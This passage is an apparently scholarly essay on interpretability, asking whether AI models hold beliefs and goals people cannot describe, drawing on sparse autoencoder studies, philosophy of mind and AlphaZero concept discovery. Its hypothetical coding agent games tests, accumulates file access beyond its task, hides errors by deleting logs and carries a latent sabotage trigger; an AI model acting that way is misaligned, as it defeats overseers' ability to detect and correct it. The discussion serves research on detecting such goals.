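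People can describe any direction exactly by writing down its coordinates, but 20 kilobytes of coordinates don't help a reader understand what the direction means or predict which texts will activate it. The cardinality argument separates properties that have a finite description from properties that have none. It therefore can't separate the representations people can interpret from the ones they can't, because both kinds have finite descriptions.

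The remaining gap is one of length. A useful gloss might run to ten words, and some features may need a description too long for anyone to use. Counting can't tell us whether such features exist. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 different ten-word strings, and even the dictionary of 34 million features would need only a tiny fraction of them. Whether a short string that makes sense to us picks out the same cases as a feature depends on what the network learned.

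*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a theorem about length as showing that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This theorem is more relevant than Cantor's because it concerns the model rather than every conceivable property of the model's states. But the failures might be few and unimportant, and a verbal description of a feature only has to predict roughly what the feature will do.

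Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, defend a more moderate position that fits the length gap well. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, but allow that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, if at tedious length. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They propose coining new words for machine concepts and learning to use them, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". On this view, people could learn to interpret much of what they can't interpret today, but the legibility definition would exclude it until they did. Pierucci and colleagues' bolder claim would require a feature that people could not understand however many new words they coined.

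### Why researchers keep finding familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, about how researchers search. A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet interpretability researchers keep finding concepts such as refusal, sentiment, deception and location. The paper compares this to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why we have seen no sign of other intelligent life in so vast a universe. Its explanation is that researchers use methods that mostly look for what people can already name. A probe needs labelled examples. Another method, network dissection, compares parts of an image classifier with a fixed vocabulary of objects, textures and colours. A third starts with a personality trait described in plain language.

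In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) explains why one popular method can only test for concepts people already have. To test whether an image classifier uses the concept of a basketball, researchers collect pictures with and without basketballs, record the network's activations, and fit a boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is called the "concept vector". If moving an activation along it changes the network's predictions, the researchers conclude that the concept matters to the network. They can't do this for a concept that nobody has, because nobody could collect the pictures. Even for a familiar concept, the vector may represent something else, such as the color orange if basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures.

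*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) already objected that such methods could test only concepts that people had identified and labelled in advance. Hewitt and colleagues add that a familiar label can hide a difference between a model's concept and the human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found that the activity of a single unit in a network correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, to remind researchers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out.

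The sampling argument shows that a record of familiar findings is weak evidence about the rest of a model. But it provides no evidence that the rest is strange, since a search that can't detect unfamiliar concepts would return the same results whether or not there were any. Freiesleben goes further, speculating explicitly that the concepts useful for prediction probably include many more that humans don't use than ones they do. For language models in particular, there is also reason to expect a large overlap with human concepts because these models learn mostly from text that people wrote, as Pierucci and colleagues accept.

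### Do unsupervised methods settle it?

An obvious objection is that some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, find features without starting from human labels, and people can still describe many of those features convincingly. If models mostly used concepts foreign to humans, one would expect most of these features to be unintelligible. Pierucci and colleagues answer that researchers judge even these methods by whether people can label the results. That would help explain which methods become popular and which features appear in papers, but not why so many features in a single dictionary are readable.

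Some recent evidence favours the reply. If you train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations from different random starting points, some features appear both times (stable features) and others don't (unstable features). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that stable features get noticeably better explanations, meaning that a language model given the explanation is better at picking out the texts that activate the feature. Stable features more often concern how words function in context, while unstable ones more often concern spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Among reasonably good explanations, the word "phrase" appeared in 32% of those for stable features and 4.1% of those for unstable ones. One would expect the reverse if the readable features were accidents of training and the model's real features were foreign to human concepts. However, *Sparse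 Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions that a feature's recurrence doesn't show that its description is right, since one description may fit several unrelated features.

A more serious problem for the reply comes from untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models of various sizes with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature. It then read passages with certain words marked and, using only the explanation, judged whether the marked words were the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained networks'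 features. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell close to chance.

A random network has no concepts of its own. Its features are readable because the input text has structure that people recognise, and some of that structure survives processing by random weights. So when a tool finds millions of readable features in a trained model, some of them may reflect the structure of English more than what the model learned. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas features in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Training does seem to add something more abstract, but it barely affects the standard score.

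These methods also build in assumptions that affect which concepts they find. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) points out that a flexible enough system can reach the same accuracy with interpretable concepts as with uninterpretable ones, so a method needs some criterion besides accuracy to favour the interpretable ones. A sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at once, and *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that autoencoders built on different assumptions recover different concepts from the same model. The preference for sparseness may favour human concepts in particular. Heap and colleagues note that a given concept, such as "serendipitous", comes up only rarely in language, so a tool that looks for rarely active features may find human concepts even without labels.

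However, a tool's assumptions can also make it miss concepts that humans understand. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines how assuming that concepts are directions limits what sparse autoencoders can recover when a concept has a more complicated shape. For example, researchers have found that some models arrange the days of the week, which everyone understands, in a circle.

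*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects on a model's output. Researchers who choose features by what activates them can also miss the features that would change the output as desired. Since the dispute is over what models *use*, the number of well-labelled features is the wrong measure. A fairer survey would pick features by their effect on the model's behaviour before labelling them. It would then measure how many had a description that held up on new cases, and compare the result with that for a random network.

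Unsupervised tools recover many familiar concepts, so it is hard to believe that trained models are entirely strange. But these findings don't yet show how much of what drives the models' behaviour is familiar.

### Proxies for concepts

The philosopher of science Florian Boge raises a similar worry without granting that neural networks have concepts. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), he argues that they have *functional concept proxies*. Something is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the causal roles a concept would play in those tasks but fails to play them in some other task.

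Boge's best examples come from physics. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained a network in 2018 to classify simulated particle collisions, then adjusted the data to remove information about the mass of a decayed particle. In one version of the experiment, the network's performance fell to chance. It had apparently been relying on mass, which it had derived from simpler measurements. In another study, a network called SciNet learned to predict a pendulum's future positions from its past ones. It had three internal units for summarising the motion. One came to track the damping constant and another the spring constant, the two quantities a physicist would use, and the third stayed almost inactive.

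Boge doesn't think the collision network had the concept of mass. It had no notion of particles scattering or decaying, and would have failed at any task that depended on them. He is equally sceptical of attributing unfamiliar concepts to networks. He considers it "quite a stretch" to say a classifier has alien concepts when a small change to an image makes it mistake a panda for a gibbon.

But a proxy is enough to cause trouble. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Boge worries about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, where a network succeeds because it has picked up on something real and general for which people have no concept. He thinks this is likely but not guaranteed. His evidence is indirect, since physicists already understood mass and the spring constant. The SciNet researchers could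 recognise what the units tracked only because they knew which constants to compare them with. If the quantities had been unknown, the researchers would have found two active units but not known what to plot them against.

Even if Boge agreed that a state with no human counterpart isn't a concept, the network would still outperform people by using something they don't understand. This undercuts one defense of the legibility definition, which is that such a state can't be part of a belief because it isn't a concept. If a model had a proxy for deception that worked in every situation it was likely to encounter, its developers would gain nothing by refusing to call it a concept. Boge's standard is also looser than Pierucci and colleagues' first test, because it requires only good evidence that the system exploits a certain kind of information, without anyone having to locate the proxy inside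 the network.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng claims that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that human-readable rules can't fully capture. He argues by contradiction. If we could fully explain a language model, some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such set of rules exists.

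The argument mistakenly equates all readable rules with the expert systems that people built. Those programs failed because of what their engineers managed to write down, so their failure isn't evidence about rules that researchers might extract from a trained network. Even if the proof worked, it would show only that no set of rules covers everything a language model can do, not that the valuable part is the same as the unexplainable part. If researchers fully explained how a model adds numbers, its ability to add would be just as valuable as before.

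Cheng also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model couldn't explain itself. But that theorem concerns which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a complete description of its own workings, and programmers have long written programs that print their own source code.

The paper's more interesting argument is about skill. In an old Chinese story, a butcher named Cook Ding carves an ox perfectly but can't put his knowledge into words. The right angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, and so on. Cheng says that rules can't capture variables that all depend on one another continuously, so the knowledge can't be written down even in principle. But physicists often write equations for such variables, as they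 do for planets that pull on one another. Cheng also concedes that language can "in theory" describe any phenomenon, given a thick enough manual, which again leaves only a gap in length.

Much of what a language model does well plausibly depends on more detail than anyone could usefully write down. But abilities are different from beliefs and goals. Most cyclists can tell you where they are going even though they can't explain how they keep their balance. A model might likewise pursue a goal that anyone could state in a sentence, using skills that nobody can explain.

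## Defining beliefs and goals by what they do

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting the rival's play, because opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet no part of the program meant "I should get my queen out early". The habit came from the way the program's many explicit representations worked together.

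The legibility definition cannot count this habit as a goal. A definition based on what a state does can, but the answer depends on which of two versions is used. Under a *causal-role* definition, a goal is a state inside the system that does a goal's job, such as combining with the system's beliefs to select actions. Under a *behavioural* definition, a system has a goal if it acts, and would act in other situations, as something with that goal would. The rival program has the goal of getting its queen out early under the behavioural definition. It is doubtful that it has this goal under the causal-role definition, since no single state inside the program does the job.

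Philosophers of mind draw a similar distinction. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast representationalists, who look for belief and desire "inside the head", with philosophers who put few requirements on how a believer is organised inside. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both ChatGPT's internal representations and its dispositions to act to find out whether it has beliefs, desires and intentions.

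### Goals with no feature of their own

Critics within interpretability research have used cases like the queen to argue against the *strong feature hypothesis*, the view that networks represent everything as directions, each standing for one thing that people can understand on its own. They accept that networks represent many things as directions but doubt that networks represent everything this way. If the hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation, and a safety team could check each entry for danger.

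One reason for doubt is that some part of a network must eventually produce an answer without looking anything up. Suppose a network chooses a legal chess move by consulting an internal picture of the board. It still has to choose a legal move on the pictured board, which is nearly the same problem. The network could store the rule for how knights move and consult it, but it could also have circuits that produce legal knight moves without a stored rule.

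A program that searches can also have a tacit goal, as with the chess program that seems to favor discovered attacks. Many classic arguments about dangerous AI concern this kind of planning by search. Chess programs show that tacit goals are possible, but they don't show that language models have them, because language models have no such search built in.

Some explicit states are hard to interpret because they track a step in the model's own computation and correspond to nothing in the text it is reading. An example is a variable that counts passes through an internal loop. A labeller who looked at the passages that activate it would find no common theme, and would have to understand its role in the procedure before they could interpret it.

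Despite these arguments, looking for features is still useful. Finding a feature for planned sabotage would be alarming, whatever else the network contains. But searching the whole catalogue of features without finding one doesn't show that the network won't sabotage anything, because the tendency may not correspond to any feature in the catalogue. This would be true even if every feature in it were described perfectly.

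### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers wants to find a system's beliefs and goals by examining its computation, without first settling whether it has a mind. He therefore widens the category of propositional attitudes. A *generalised propositional attitude* is, roughly, a state that is about how things are or should be and that helps explain what the system does, whether or not the state is mental. A thermostat plausibly has one that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and another that aims at 70. The content of such a state need not be structured like a sentence. For example, a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings can be right or wrong about where things are.

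Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. The first is *information*, where a state represents cats if it tends to become active when cats are around. The second is *use*, where a state represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats. Neither seems to be enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, while use often leaves it unclear which of several things a state represents.

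Chalmers's central proposal is *thought logging*, in which a second system takes a specification of an AI's computation, perhaps with facts about its environment, and lists the AI's attitudes as they change. In his toy example, a chess player's log would record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A reader could use such a log to distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", which a list of active concepts would not allow.

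A complete log would be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the most significant attitudes, or only *occurrent* ones, those active at the time. *Dispositional* attitudes are held but inactive, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He says a neural network's activations would encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode its dispositional ones. A more ambitious log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it.

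Chalmers takes the idea partly from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out everything a man called Karl believes and desires from the physical facts about him. Lewis gave each attitude a content that could be expressed by a sentence in our language or Karl's. Chalmers drops this restriction. Some of a system's attitudes might have contents that neither our language nor its own can express, and a logger would need new notation to record them, perhaps imperfectly. Chalmers wants the log for human readers, but he doesn't make readability a condition for having an attitude.

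Nobody can yet build a general thought logger, and existing methods show why. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but the researchers had to choose the kinds of fact in advance. Meng and colleagues (2022) found a layer that seemed to store the Eiffel Tower's location and altered it so that the model put the tower in Rome. The altered model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when later researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edited state had some of a belief's effects but not others, which is a reason to test a state for a wide range of effects before calling it a belief.

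Chalmers takes a more behavioural approach in a later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which describes chatbots as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that *p*. Interpretationists use the same condition to define belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. Someone who thinks real belief requires consciousness can therefore agree that a model quasi-believes it has solved a puzzle, and discuss what the model will do next.

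The two proposals can give different results. If the rival chess program had been a chatbot, it would have quasi-desired to get its queen out early, with its games as the evidence. A thought logger would have to derive the same entry from the program's code as a whole, because no component would correspond to it. Chalmers says that a system can have attitudes without an architecture built around them, so the entry could still be correct.

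### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in detail the role a belief would have to play in a language model. They argue that the usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't work on models. We can ask someone to choose between getting a dollar if P is true and getting a dollar if Q is true, but a model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a marker that it attaches to statements it takes to be true and then uses in deciding what to write. They set four standards for such a marker, which it can meet to varying degrees.

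*Accuracy* means that what researchers decode from the marker should mostly be true on subjects we would expect the model to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But a probe can pass this test for bad reasons. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", using data that contained no negated statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing.

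*Coherence* means that beliefs should fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and a marker that works for two statements should also work for the statement that joins them with "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that strongly believed both that it does and that it doesn't would score badly on coherence. But properties other than the model's own belief can also be coherent, such as being what most Westerners believe.

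*Uniformity* means that one way of decoding the marker should work across subjects, so that researchers who learn to read beliefs about cities can also read beliefs about job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against it. In a study by Marks and Tegmark, the direction that separated true from false seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests this could be because a model has one general truth direction that carries over to new topics and another that depends on whether the statement is negated.

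*Use* means that the model relies on the marker when it produces its output. Suppose researchers ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the marker. The new answer has to make sense given what the model now takes to be true, because damaging a network can also change its answers.

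In practice, the four standards favour content that people can state, though none of them mentions a gloss. Researchers can measure accuracy only with statements whose truth they know, so they can't score a belief that no sentence expresses. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that a representation that played a belief-like role but that we could not easily interpret or measure "would not count" as one that can fruitfully play the role of belief.

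That sounds close to the legibility definition, but the reason for it is practical. Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it is worthwhile for researchers to treat a representation as a belief. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect its form to change as methods improve. If a model tracked truth piecemeal, in a way no single method could decode, they would say it had beliefs in some sense but no unified representation of them. A safety team could use their standards to decide when a belief detector is good enough to trust, and still worry about whatever it can't find.

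### Starting from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal evidence is too fragile to establish which attitude a model has, because the same finding often fits several different attitudes. They therefore think it is a mistake to start by writing down what beliefs, desires or intentions do, look for an internal representation that does it, and conclude that the model has the corresponding attitude.

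The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides action, is fairly coherent and can cover many subjects, so an accepted statement might meet much the same standards as a believed one. We can tell the two apart by changing the situation, because acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief should change only in response to evidence. Showing that a probe separates true statements from false ones is not enough to tell whether it has found belief or acceptance.

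The same problem affects intentions. In one experiment, a model writing a couplet chose "hat" as its final rhyme, but the alternative "cat" continued to influence it. Williams reviewed the evidence and took such influence as evidence against the kind of commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose ways of carrying out a plan that leave room for a plan B. Even a correct measurement of the model's features might therefore not settle whether the model had an intention.

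They want researchers to study behaviour first, across many settings, and use what they learn to decide what to look for inside. The example they follow comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had mapped one of the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that signals of this kind mostly came from other fish, and that prey produced much more local ones. The researchers then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

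With language models, researchers can vary settings such as the instructions, the available tools and the conversation so far. Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models, for example, whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. They repeated both tests after the models had debated the question or read about it. The stated opinions shifted significantly, and the choices shifted with them. The researchers did not need to examine activations, and Friedman and Duede point out that one can report the result without claiming that the models really believed anything.

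The argument is strongest against a single probe trained on one kind of data, and weaker against internal evidence in general, since researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence while recording activations, and look for a state that changes with one but not the other. Friedman and Duede largely allow for this, denying only that internal tools provide most of the answer. Their case has also grown stronger as models have changed. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could say that the behaviour of language models was too limited to reveal much about their beliefs, but a model that writes software, searches the web and sends emails gives observers far more behaviour to study.

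Behavioural research still depends partly on human concepts, because researchers have to decide which situations to set up and which actions to count as the same. A team that tests for deception and self-preservation may see only noise in behaviour that serves an aim it never considered.

### Four cases

The definitions come apart clearly if we imagine four findings about a coding agent:

1. **A glossed goal that drives action.** Researchers find a feature that they describe as "make the tests pass". When they amplify it, the agent tries harder to pass them, by whatever means are available.
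2. **An unglossed direction that drives action.** Another direction leads the agent to choose different steps in different projects, all of which make some outcome more likely. No description of the direction has held up.
3. **A tacit tendency.** The agent reliably acquires more access to files than its task needs. The tendency comes from many small habits, and no single representation produces it.
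4. **A readable feature with no effect.** A feature is active whenever honesty is relevant, and its gloss, "be honest", predicts this well. Removing or amplifying it changes nothing.

| Case | Legibility definition | Causal-role definition | Behavioural definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossed goal that drives action | Allows it | Counts it | Counts it |
| Unglossed direction that drives action | Excludes it | Counts it, if it works like a goal | Counts the goal but does not locate the direction |
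| Tacit tendency with no single representation | Excludes it | Excludes it, if one state must play the role | Counts it, if the tendency works like a goal |
| Readable feature with no effect | Allows it | Excludes it | Excludes it |

The legibility definition allows the first case to count as a goal but doesn't require it, because being readable is necessary for a goal but not sufficient. It allows the useless honesty feature in the fourth case for the same reason. Its defenders could exclude that feature by adding that a goal must also affect behaviour. Hoang and Chatterjee found that features with clear descriptions can have weak effects, so there is a real risk that a team would mistake the honesty feature for a goal and trust the agent for no good reason.

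Adding that requirement wouldn't help with the second case, where the legibility definition excludes something that is already steering the agent. The causal-role definition works best here because it counts the direction as a goal and shows the team where to intervene. Someone who observed only the agent's behaviour might notice what it was bringing about, but would have to look inside the agent to find out how.

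The third case is a problem for the legibility definition in a different way. The definition applies to internal states, and no single state here can be interpreted as the agent's tendency to collect access it doesn't need, even though the tendency is easy to describe in plain English. A causal-role theorist could still include the tendency by letting the whole network play the causal role. But that would make the causal-role definition much like the behavioural one, and it would lose the advantage of locating the goal.

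For safety work, it seems sensible to take a finding seriously if it meets either the causal-role or the behavioural definition. The two definitions leave out different states, and neither leaves out a state merely because people can't describe it.

### Does this count too much?

Almost anything has effects, so defining goals by their causal role risks attributing them to almost everything. Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires "cheap". A Roomba with a map behaves as if it believes the apartment has a certain shape and wants to cover it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the early chatbot ELIZA could also be said to quasi-desire to learn more about the person typing. If "quasi-desire" applies equally to ELIZA and a modern model, the term doesn't help explain how they differ.

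Interpretationists already accept an attribution of beliefs and goals only if it explains behaviour well. In Dennett's version, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, the attribution has to explain a system's behaviour *better* than treating the system as a physical object or an artifact would. A thermostat probably fails this test, because "it switches the heating on below 70 degrees" already predicts what it does. The chess program passes more easily, because its opponent can't work through its calculations during a game.

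A causal-role definition needs a similar restriction. A direction that makes an agent leave out the word "error" affects its output, but that may be only a verbal habit. To find out whether it works like a goal of hiding mistakes, researchers could stop the agent from rewording its reports and see whether it starts deleting log files instead. If it does, the direction controls more than a word. Chalmers regards something like this as part of what desire means: a system that desires an outcome will take actions it believes will bring it about.

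Congdon also objects that a model's quasi-beliefs change too easily. If one prompt can turn a helpful assistant into a villain with the opposite opinions, Congdon thinks the model has a context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. This sensitivity to prompts is a good reason to state where an attribution applies, but not to ignore it, because an agent that pursues a harmful aim only when playing a villain can still do harm.

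Counting too many states as beliefs or goals is a problem, since a safety team can't investigate every thermostat-like mechanism in a large network. The team can start with states that have large effects or that produce the same result in a new way when the old way fails, but it can't prioritize a state that the definition has already excluded.

### Goals that have not acted yet

Suppose an agent will sabotage its work if it learns that a certain company owns the code, but it has not yet learned this about any project. Its record so far is the same as a harmless agent's. A behavioural definition can still count the goal, because it includes what the agent *would* do. But evidence of the goal is hard to get, because nobody can test the agent in every situation.

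Friedman and Duede accept this limit. They recommend *severe* tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false, but behaviour in one setting, they add, need not carry over to another. They call the resulting slow progress "a feature not a bug", because it discourages researchers from claiming more than they have shown. This is sound advice about what to conclude from a test, but a developer deciding whether to release the agent still needs some view about untested settings.

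Inspecting a model's internals may not reveal a goal before it becomes active. On Chalmers's account, an inactive attitude is in the weights, so a log of active attitudes would not include the sabotage goal until the agent learned who owned the code. Even if a trace of the goal appeared in the activations earlier, it might have no effect in any test and look the same as the useless honesty feature. "No effect" in the table therefore means only no effect in the situations that researchers have tried.

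Unlike researchers who only observe behaviour, those who look inside an agent can activate an inactive direction and see whether the agent acts differently, without guessing what would normally trigger it. They don't need a human-readable description of the direction to do this, but they need a way to choose which of millions of directions to activate and an idea of which changes in behaviour would matter.

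## Whether trained models use concepts people lack

There is some evidence that trained models use concepts people haven't discovered, and the best of it comes from chess. People have studied the game for centuries and written down much of what they know, yet programs now play far better than anyone, so there is a good chance that the programs use something people have missed.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

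AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search explores how play might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that human players lacked. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles.

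The researchers couldn't label examples of concepts that nobody had yet, so they relied on the program's own preferences. In any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that was more strongly present all along the chosen line than along the rejected ones:

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen line and a rejected line. If the program chooses a line because it gains space, a direction that represents space should satisfy this condition. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, and they favoured directions with few nonzero entries. They used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the directions would reflect what the program learned late in training.

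A direction found this way might still represent something club players already know. To check whether the concepts were new, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the human positions were no less varied as inputs. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

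This filter measures what appears in human games, which is not quite the same as what humans understand. A grandmaster may know an idea well but seldom get to play it because opponents avoid it. Better evidence of novelty comes from testing grandmasters on puzzles based on the concepts, without telling them what the concepts were. They tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for it, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts.

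| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Performance, measured by how often grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move, improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board to provoke a pawn move that weakened the position of Black's king, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

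Players already knew how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens. The new part was a way of combining and prioritising these familiar ideas, which is how many human concepts are made. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what the examples of this concept have in common. Even so, the grandmaster who studied them solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so a person can apparently partly learn a concept that nobody can yet describe. The legibility definition would still exclude this concept, because the definition requires a description and the grandmaster had only learned to find some of the moves.

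The experiment's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. The grandmasters might have improved as much from studying unrelated AlphaZero games, simply by learning to consider stranger moves. The researchers mention this possibility and reply that top players already look for such moves. They had run this kind of comparison on a network, but not on people.

The researchers checked that each concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the concept's example positions and testing it on the rest. Before this training, the earlier version agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the examples. It learned much faster from a concept's own examples than from random positions. The teachability check removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

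Filtering for teachability suited the AlphaZero study's aim of teaching concepts, but it also removed the cases most relevant to whether models use concepts people *can't* learn. Many of the discarded directions were probably useless because they fitted only one position, though any concept too intricate to learn from a small set of examples would have been discarded with them. The study is therefore good, though not conclusive, evidence that a trained model used concepts that the world's best players lacked. It provides very little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

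### Why human concepts fade in a chess network

Another chess study seems to show that a network's later layers depart from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers trained probes to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, at four of its 18 layers. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 their accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would score about 50%.

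Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift toward "alien representations". But a probe's failure to find a human concept does not show that those layers contain an alien one, and the drop has more ordinary explanations.

A layer close to the output may no longer need to represent a concept such as a knight outpost separately if earlier layers have already taken it into account in scoring the chess move.

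The deeper layers may also still hold the information in a different format. Two of the three kinds of probe used the activation for a single token and could separate the examples only with a flat boundary, so they would miss a concept that the network had spread over several tokens or encoded in a more complicated shape. The third kind read all 79 tokens through a small network, and its accuracy also fell in the deeper layers. But it scored only 57% to 67% on ordinary chess positions to begin with, so that drop isn't very informative.

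The network may instead have merged the concept into a broader one that people also have. Schut and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why individual pieces were slightly harder to detect in the part of AlphaZero that estimates who is winning. That part might represent "bishop or knight" without representing bishops separately.

Their results are also evidence against a general rule that stronger play makes human concepts unreadable. AlphaZero is an extremely strong player, yet directions for human strategic concepts were easy to find in its late layers, close to its output. The researchers drew on the same collection of strategy puzzles as Lomasov and colleagues, and the directions they found held about 90% of the time on new positions. We can't compare the two studies' figures directly because the studies used different networks and scored their methods differently. When the researchers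 shifted AlphaZero's activations along the better directions, it solved more of the matching puzzles, which suggests that it was using the concepts.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that randomises the pieces' starting positions, making memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess became less accurate, and the best probe for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers take this as evidence that the network had memorised patterns without really grasping the concept. The drop could equally mean that the probe had learned a shortcut, such as detecting the pawn structures that usually accompany an outpost in ordinary games.

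The study only used probes, but interventions could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could erase the outpost direction in an early layer and see whether the network's moves changed. They could also train a second network to reconstruct the early activations from those at layer 15. If this recovered the outpost information, only its format had changed. If it didn't, but erasing the direction early on changed the moves, the network had used the concept and then discarded it. Neither result would require the network to have a concept that people lack.

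### Patterns in photographs that people don't see

Older evidence from image classifiers suggests that networks rely on things people don't notice. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors, which many researchers regarded as glitches, often come from real patterns in photographs that people don't perceive but that help predict what a photograph shows.

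Their "feature" is a measurable property of the image, not a direction in the network's activations. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it goes with the right label on average:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

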